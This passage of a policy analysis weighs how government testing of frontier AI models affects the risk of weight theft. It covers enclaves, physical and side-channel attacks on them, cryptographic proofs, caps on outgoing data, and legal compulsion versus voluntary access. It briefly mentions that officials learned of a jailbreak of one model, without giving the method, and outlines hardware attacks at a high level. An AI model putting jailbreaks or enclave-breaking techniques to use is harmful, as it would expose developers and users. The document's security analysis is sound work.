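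Schnabl and colleagues measured the cost of running a model in Amazon enclaves. The enclaves had no graphics chips, the processors that normally run AI models, so they chose a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to four bits each. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics chip produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. Most of the 48-fold difference in cost came from doing without a graphics chip, since the enclave itself only about doubled the price.

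Graphics chips that support confidential computing remove most of that slowdown. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown below 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with a company's real model and an evaluator's real secret questions. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused questions from the AILuminate benchmark, on subjects including chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

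The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. Google found it too difficult to rebuild the model's software entirely from open components, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and the enclave was in Google's cloud. This arrangement was safe for the weights, which never had to leave Google's infrastructure, but an agency with classified questions would probably want stronger guarantees.

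The trial also used only one Nvidia H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need 20 of those just to hold its weights. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that the technology could not yet span several graphics chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Eight Blackwell B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, could hold Kimi K3. Testing a frontier model in a single protected server therefore looks feasible, but there is no published trial at that size. Trask and colleagues give clusters of many servers as their next goal.

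Both governments are interested in this technology. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement in March covering tests in which models or questions must stay secret, including for national security. The UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, sought specialists in confidential computing and in devices that pass data between networks with different classification levels. Developers may also adopt the technology for their own reasons. Irregular and Anthropic have published a white paper on using it to protect a model's weights while the model serves customers, which would also reduce the risk of theft from the developer.

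### How the hardware can fail

Confidential computing protects much better against an intruder on the network than against someone who can open the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between a processor and its memory. It cost under $1,000 and used mostly second-hand parts, whereas an earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used it to extract the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations, and could then run AI programs without protection while passing Nvidia's checks. AMD's enclaves were also vulnerable. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update, and Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks outside what their enclaves should prevent. SecurityWeek compared the attack with WireTap and Battering RAM, two other physical attacks from 2025.

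Whoever hosts the machine therefore has an advantage. A corrupt technician or a spy could try to extract the weights if the machine is at the agency, and an employee could try to extract the questions if it is at the developer. A sensible compromise is to put the machine in a locked room at the developer's site that neither side can enter alone.

A copy in an enclave at an agency would still be safer than an ordinary copy there. Suppose intruders have a 2 per cent yearly chance of reaching the agency's machine, and one in five of those who reach it could also defeat the enclave. The yearly chance of theft from the agency is then 0.4 per cent. If the chance of theft from the developer is 10 per cent, the agency's copy adds 0.36 percentage points to the overall risk, compared with 1.8 without the enclave. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and it would be much higher for a state with an agent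 inside the building.

An attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. SC Magazine UK reported in 2026 that researchers had tried seven ways of tying an attestation to a particular connection. All seven were vulnerable to a relay attack, in which a user checks a genuine server but sends the data to a malicious one. Such an attack could trick a developer into releasing its key to a thief's computer. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places, which is practical for a testing agency with one or two machines.

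Chips also leak information while they calculate. *Kraken* (2026) describes improved methods for working out a model's weights from a chip's electromagnetic emissions, and reports that leakage from a language model was detectable at a distance. Encrypting the memory doesn't prevent this attack, because the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. But the language-model demonstration used an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and detecting some leakage falls far short of recovering trillions of weights from a rack of servers.

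Finally, everyone has to trust the chip maker. If the secrets in its chips leaked, or it misused the keys used to authenticate them, an attestation would prove nothing. For their study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct how Nvidia's system works because the system is proprietary, complex and partly undocumented. Outsiders can't easily confirm that it does what Nvidia promises. An agency or developer that uses Nvidia's chips already relies on the company to some extent, but an enclave requires more trust, because both sides would depend on Nvidia's design to protect their secrets.

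### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights, runs the model on a question and produces a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer. The agency can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. This could confirm that a released model is the tested one even if the developer controls every machine.

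However, these proofs take a great deal of computing. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than theirs, and in March 2026 *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* called its computing demands "prohibitive" compared with enclaves. A 2024 system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had run correctly. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights, and a serious test needs thousands of answers. The proofs also wouldn't keep classified questions secret from the developer, who has to see a question to answer it. Other cryptographic methods can hide the questions, but they are also very slow for large models.

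### Limiting how much data can leave

A much simpler protection is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, a thief would need 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to copy a terabyte (8 trillion bits).

| Limit on outgoing data | One terabyte | Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours |
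| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 144 days |

The strictest of these limits would hardly affect testers who only ask questions. A model writing 100 tokens a second produces about 400 characters, or 3,200 bits, per second, so a 1 megabit-per-second connection could carry around 300 such conversations at once.

The limit gives defenders time to notice a theft only if somebody is watching. It can also give them less time than the table shows. A thief inside the system could compress a terabyte of sixteen-bit weights to four bits each, with some loss of quality, and then send only 250 gigabytes. At 1 megabit per second that takes 23 days, which fits inside the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409. A cap on the total amount of data would be safer than a cap on speed alone. A cap of 10 gigabytes for the whole test would allow about 2.5 billion tokens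 of text, but only 1 per cent of a terabyte file, or 4 per cent of the compressed version.

Neither kind of cap stops a thief who uses a portable drive or a route it doesn't cover, as happened at the CIA and the IRS. Small secrets also get through. Ten megabytes of notes on training methods would take only 80 seconds at 1 megabit per second. Sometimes a small part of the weights is enough. *Kraken* points out that developers often adapt a public model by changing a small subset of its weights, and a thief who has the public model needs only the changes. At the same speed, one gigabyte of changes would take 2.2 hours. A thief who had already stolen an earlier version of a closed model would also need only the changes, if the update were similarly small.

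White-box tests are harder to fit under a cap on outgoing data. If one layer of a model has 10,000 activations for each token, at two bytes each, recording that layer at 100 tokens a second produces 16 megabits per second. The testers would have to analyse the activations on the developer's computers and send out only a summary. This is also safer, since Casper and colleagues warn that someone might be able to reconstruct the weights from some internal measurements, such as the products of weights and activations. They suggest a procedure for developers to object to particular requests and for someone to rule on the objections. A cap limits only how much data leaves, so a person or a program also has to check whether what the testers take out could reveal the weights.

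## Does legal compulsion add risk that voluntary access lacks?

Legal compulsion affects the risk of weight theft by taking away the developer's say over which agencies get access, on what terms and for how long. It doesn't make a login easier to steal or a copy easier to reach. Testers can run nearly every kind of test while the weights stay with the developer, but someone has to insist on that arrangement. The developer can do so under a voluntary agreement because it can always refuse access, whereas under a law it can do so only if the law allows it.

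### Losing the power to refuse

A developer that grants access voluntarily can pause it. Anthropic did so in the summer of 2026, when it paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models until testers adopted safer practices. Under the U.S. Senate's S. 2938, a developer that stopped cooperating would face daily fines and a ban on deployment. It could still ask the Energy Department to improve the department's own security, but it would have little to bargain with.

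Voluntary terms are also easier to revise. OpenAI and Anthropic had updated their 2024 agreements with CAISI by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Only Congress can revise a statute, and the programme in S. 2938 would last seven years.

A hypothetical example shows how much the right to refuse an agency can reduce risk. Suppose three agencies each want a copy of a model for a year, and their chances of losing it are 1, 2 and 10 per cent. If the developer can refuse the weakest agency, the chance that at least one of the others loses the model is about 3 per cent. If the developer must supply all three, the chance of at least one loss is 12.7 per cent. Most of the risk comes from the weakest agency, so being able to refuse it matters more than small security improvements at the other two.

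But the developer has to know which agency is careless, and outsiders can rarely inspect a government test network. The developer may also cite security when its real objection is to being tested. A developer with poor security has good reason to keep officials out, and only a law can make it let them in. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A voluntary scheme can also miss willing companies. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported in August that firms the administration had not briefed might stay out of its unpublished framework because they knew too little about it.

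If a law required such a developer to give access, even a small improvement in its security could outweigh the risk from testing. On the earlier illustrative figures, cutting its chance of losing the weights from 10 to 9.99 per cent would offset the risk from a month of remote testing. But the law would bring this benefit only if it required security inspections, because testing whether a model can design a weapon doesn't involve checking how the company stores its weights.

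### A fixed and public target

Foreign intelligence services can learn from a statute which agency will receive models, and roughly when. They could then spend years recruiting someone there or getting into its network. They have much less time to prepare for a single test that a company and an agency arrange in private.

Compelled access differs less from today's voluntary arrangements than it sounds. CAISI has tested models since 2024, and anyone can read Executive Order 14409, so a spy already knows where to look. A permanent requirement also helps defenders, because an agency that expects models every year can justify building a proper facility for them. An agency that borrows a room and computers for each test is less likely to build one.

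The number of agencies reviewing models can grow whether access is compelled or voluntary. Before the president signed the order, Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that it would let intelligence and other agencies review models. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo.

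Congress could require developers to give more agencies access. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) introduced in September, would require developers to give the NSA "full access" to powerful models before release (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). If Congress passed this bill and S. 2938, a developer would have to give access to both the NSA and the Energy Department, and CAISI might still want to run its own tests. A law could avoid this duplication by naming one agency to test the models and share the results with the others.

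### Pressure without a statute

Officials can also press a developer when no law sets the terms of access. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed the executive order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, and argued that the software flaws found using the jailbreak were minor and that other public models could find them too.

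The letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

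Lawyers found the order unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department treated use of a model over a network as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) pointed out that the government had neither published the order nor explained why it applied to only one company.

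The department did not ask for a copy of the weights, and nobody had reported a theft. But developers saw how much displeasing the government could hurt them, since Anthropic lost its two best products for more than two weeks. On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that OpenAI planned a limited release at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

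This may be worse for the security of the weights than a well-drafted statute. The developer can't easily refuse, and officials have published no specific duties to protect what they receive.

### The encryption precedent

The closest precedent for the argument against compulsion comes from encryption. Police and intelligence agencies have long wanted companies to be able to unlock encrypted messages and phones for them. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), written by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, argued that no one could build such access safely. The paper said this access would force engineers to abandon good practices, such as deleting each key straight after use, and make systems more complex, which would introduce flaws that are hard to find. It would also require someone to store keys to many people's data, which would attract thieves.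 In a passage quoted by the Internet Society, the paper concluded that mandated access would "open doors through which criminals and malicious nation-states can attack".

#### Salt Typhoon

Since 1994, American law has required telephone carriers to build systems that let police tap calls with a court order. In 2024 a Chinese state-backed group known as Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. That November, the FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied some information connected with court-ordered surveillance. They also took call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

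The case supports the warning about attractive targets, since a list of wiretaps can show a foreign state which of its spies the FBI has noticed. It is weaker evidence that the wiretap law gave the hackers a way in. American agencies later said the group exploited known flaws in routers and other network equipment, and no public account shows that it entered through a wiretap system.

An older case from Greece is clearer. Vodafone Greece's exchanges contained wiretap software intended for the authorities. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used it to listen to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's.

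#### How far this applies to AI testing

With end-to-end encryption, the company that carries a message can't read it, so a law that mandates access forces the company to build a way to read messages that didn't exist before. An AI developer can already read its own weights and already serves its model to millions of customers over a network. A testing account adds a few dozen users to a system that would exist without the law.

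A wiretap must also be available at any hour and stay hidden from the person whose calls it records, which makes misuse hard to spot, as the Greek case shows. But a developer can open a tester's account for only an agreed period and monitor it throughout. The encryption argument is therefore a fairly weak objection to remote testing, although it is a good reason to keep the access simple and temporary.

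The argument is much stronger against weight transfer. An agency that held several companies' weights would be much like one that held the keys to many people's messages. A law that made every developer install the same white-box testing software could create a similar danger without moving any weights, because one flaw in the software would expose every developer. Lawmakers can avoid this by specifying what testers must be able to find out and letting each developer design its own interface.

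### Demands from several governments

Abelson and colleagues also asked whether a British company whose messaging app had Chinese users would have to give access to China's police. AI developers could face the same problem because they sell worldwide, and a government that demands weights from its own companies makes it harder for them to refuse other governments.

If ten governments each held a copy of the model's weights for a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 per cent. If they each ran a month of remote tests instead, they would together add about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of theft.

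#### The dispute over British testing

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Politico broke the story, and Deccan Chronicle carried Reuters' account in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House reportedly wanted to make sure that "US systems" were secure before the companies shared models with partners. That could refer to American computers that a new model might help someone attack, which is a different concern from theft of the model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gave the headline reason as "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model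 to the British institute.

The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The request would have done little to protect weights, because UK AISI appears to test closed models remotely. If the two governments test in turn and each takes 30 days, outsiders have access to an unreleased model for 60 days instead of 30, and it may reach the public later. That gives an intruder longer to use a model whose abilities defenders have not yet encountered. But if the first testers find a serious flaw, the developer can fix it before the second group logs in. Joint tests would avoid the delay, and the two institutes have already assessed Kimi K3 together.

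Governments can also make conflicting demands. The June letter treated use of a model over a network as an export, so British testers would presumably have needed an American licence to use Fable 5, although UK AISI had helped test its safeguards before release. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses it access, so a developer could be fined for refusing access that the US government had forbidden. To satisfy both, the developer might set up a separate copy of the model in each government's territory, which would be the worst outcome for weight security.

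#### Limits in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit when governments can force companies to disclose software. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, bars each member from requiring a company from another member to hand over source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling its software. Regulators and courts may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, "subject to safeguards against unauthorized disclosure".

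It is unclear whether this covers weights. Under the agreement, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps, whereas weights are numbers that the steps use, so a regulator could argue that weights are data and fall outside the rule. Even if the rule did cover weights, testing one model for danger would probably count as an examination, but a standing demand for every company's weights would be harder to call "specific".

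The condition about safeguards may be the most useful part. A Canadian developer such as Cohere could cite this condition if an American agency demanded its code without protecting it. The rule protects only companies from another member country, so an American developer could not use it against an American agency. It also doesn't bind the European Commission. American support for such rules has weakened. In October 2023 the United States stopped backing a similar provision in talks at the World Trade Organization, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

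### What existing secrecy law protects

Several American laws already protect business secrets in the government's hands, though mostly against leaks by officials, not theft by outsiders.

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who leaks a company's secrets faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Act covers few people outside the federal workforce, so it may not apply to an ordinary contractor like the one who stole tax returns from the IRS. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company can't sue under the Act, although it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information. The Economic Espionage Act applies to anyone who steals trade secrets, and stealing them for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, but American courts can rarely try a hacker who stays abroad.

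The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government records, but exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. Until 2019, many courts protected information more readily if a company had provided it voluntarily. The Supreme Court then adopted a simpler test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, based mainly on whether the company normally keeps the information private. Closed weights would easily meet that test. Reports about a developer's safeguards are less certain to, because the company may already have published parts of them.

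Consent still matters under some laws. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 gives extra protection to security information that companies share with the government voluntarily, but not to information they have to submit. A compulsory testing law would therefore need its own secrecy rules. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials from public requests, and limits access to incident reports to staff with a specific need to know.

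A developer might also claim compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could owe a pesticide maker money for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. But a developer whose weights were stolen from an agency would have a much harder case, since the government had not chosen to disclose them.

None of these laws requires the agency to keep a model on an isolated machine, limit who can log in, or promptly tell the developer if someone steals the weights.

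### Clauses that would limit the added risk

A testing statute could supply those protections itself. The table sets out eight clauses and the nearest equivalent in existing laws and bills.

| Clause | What it would require | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Least access | Officials use the lowest level of access that can answer their question | EU AI Act: authorities request only strictly necessary data |
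| No transfer by default | Weights stay on computers the developer controls | FRONTIER Act: developers may require auditors to work on site and forbid copying |
| Written exceptions | A senior official explains why a transfer is necessary and sets an end date | EU AI Act: a request states its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Equal security | The agency's system is at least as secure as the developer's | EU AI Act: "adequate and effective" cybersecurity |
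| Deletion with proof | The agency destroys drives and keys in front of a witness | EU AI Act: authorities delete data they no longer need |
| Breach notice | The agency tells the developer within a fixed time | FRONTIER Act: developers tell the government within 72 hours |
| Penalties | Officials and contractors answer for careless handling as well as leaks | Trade Secrets Act: up to a year in prison for disclosure |
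| Outside audit | Auditors test the agency's defences and can stop transfers | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act: a federal audit of the measures protecting weights |

The first three clauses reduce the risk of theft most, because they keep the agency from receiving a copy of the weights. An exception should require evidence that the developer's own site, a secure room or a protected chip would not be enough for the test. Otherwise an agency might ask for the weights merely because using its own computers is more convenient.

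An agency exactly as secure as the developer would satisfy the equal-security clause, yet its copy could still nearly double the risk of theft. A better clause would also set a minimum. It could require SL4 or the developer's level, whichever is higher, because a government copy will attract leading state hackers. Someone independent should check the agency's security before it receives the weights, because an agency with a testing deadline has a reason to overrate itself.

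Deletion can conflict with record-keeping rules. The Federal Records Act restricts what agencies may destroy, and weights that an agency receives under a statute might count as records. Lawmakers should specify in the statute that they do not. The FRONTIER Act creates a similar problem by requiring verifiers to keep their reports and supporting materials for at least five years. Those materials might include notes on weaknesses in a developer's security. Lawmakers could instead have the developer store the most sensitive material and let the verifier return to read it.

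The same bill treats two kinds of outside reviewer differently. An auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The developer may require the auditor to work on site and forbid them to take notes or remove anything, in order to protect cybersecurity, national security or trade secrets. A licensed verifier, who judges whether the framework is good enough, faces only "reasonable" protocols "narrowly tailored" to trade secrets and confidential business information. The developer could argue that its weights are trade secrets. But the verifier may need deeper access than the auditor, so it would make more sense to give the developer at least the same power to keep the verifier's work on site.

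If officials faced prison for an honest mistake, they might hide a breach, which would give the thief more time. A statute could severely punish concealment and reckless handling while protecting officials who report promptly. Compensation from the agency's own budget would give its managers a reason to care about security before a theft, but the compensation could never match the value of a frontier model, and the public would pay for it.

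#### Who supports these protections?

Few developers, legislators or security experts seem to have published views on these clauses individually, so their positions have to be inferred from what they have said about related proposals.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its rules for outside testers go further on security, with sealed test environments and live monitoring. The company would presumably expect at least as much of an agency that held its weights. OpenAI has called for a stronger CAISI, according to Gizmodo, which could reduce the number of agencies handling models if CAISI became the single point of contact.

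Legislators have often put access and protection in separate bills. In June 2025, Gottheimer and three colleagues introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the NSA write a guide to defending American AI against foreign adversaries (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). A Senate counterpart covers weight protection, insider threats, network access control and counterintelligence, according to PYMNTS. Fifteen months after proposing the guide, Gottheimer proposed giving the NSA full access to unreleased models. Congress could combine the two proposals by requiring the NSA to follow its own guide before it gets access to any model.

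The groups that signed ARI's letter want mandatory, independent audits. They don't ask in it for any security standard for the auditors, although one signatory, FAR.AI, has published work on protecting weights. Requiring auditors to work on site would answer part of the industry's objection without weakening the audits.

Limits on copies of the weights have the most direct support from security specialists. RAND advises developers to centralise copies and reduce the number of people who can reach them, and an agency could do the same. Abelson and colleagues wanted officials who demand access to publish detailed technical requirements, so that outside experts could look for flaws before a law took effect. For an AI testing bill, that would mean publishing the design of the access system and the agency's security standard while Congress could still change them.
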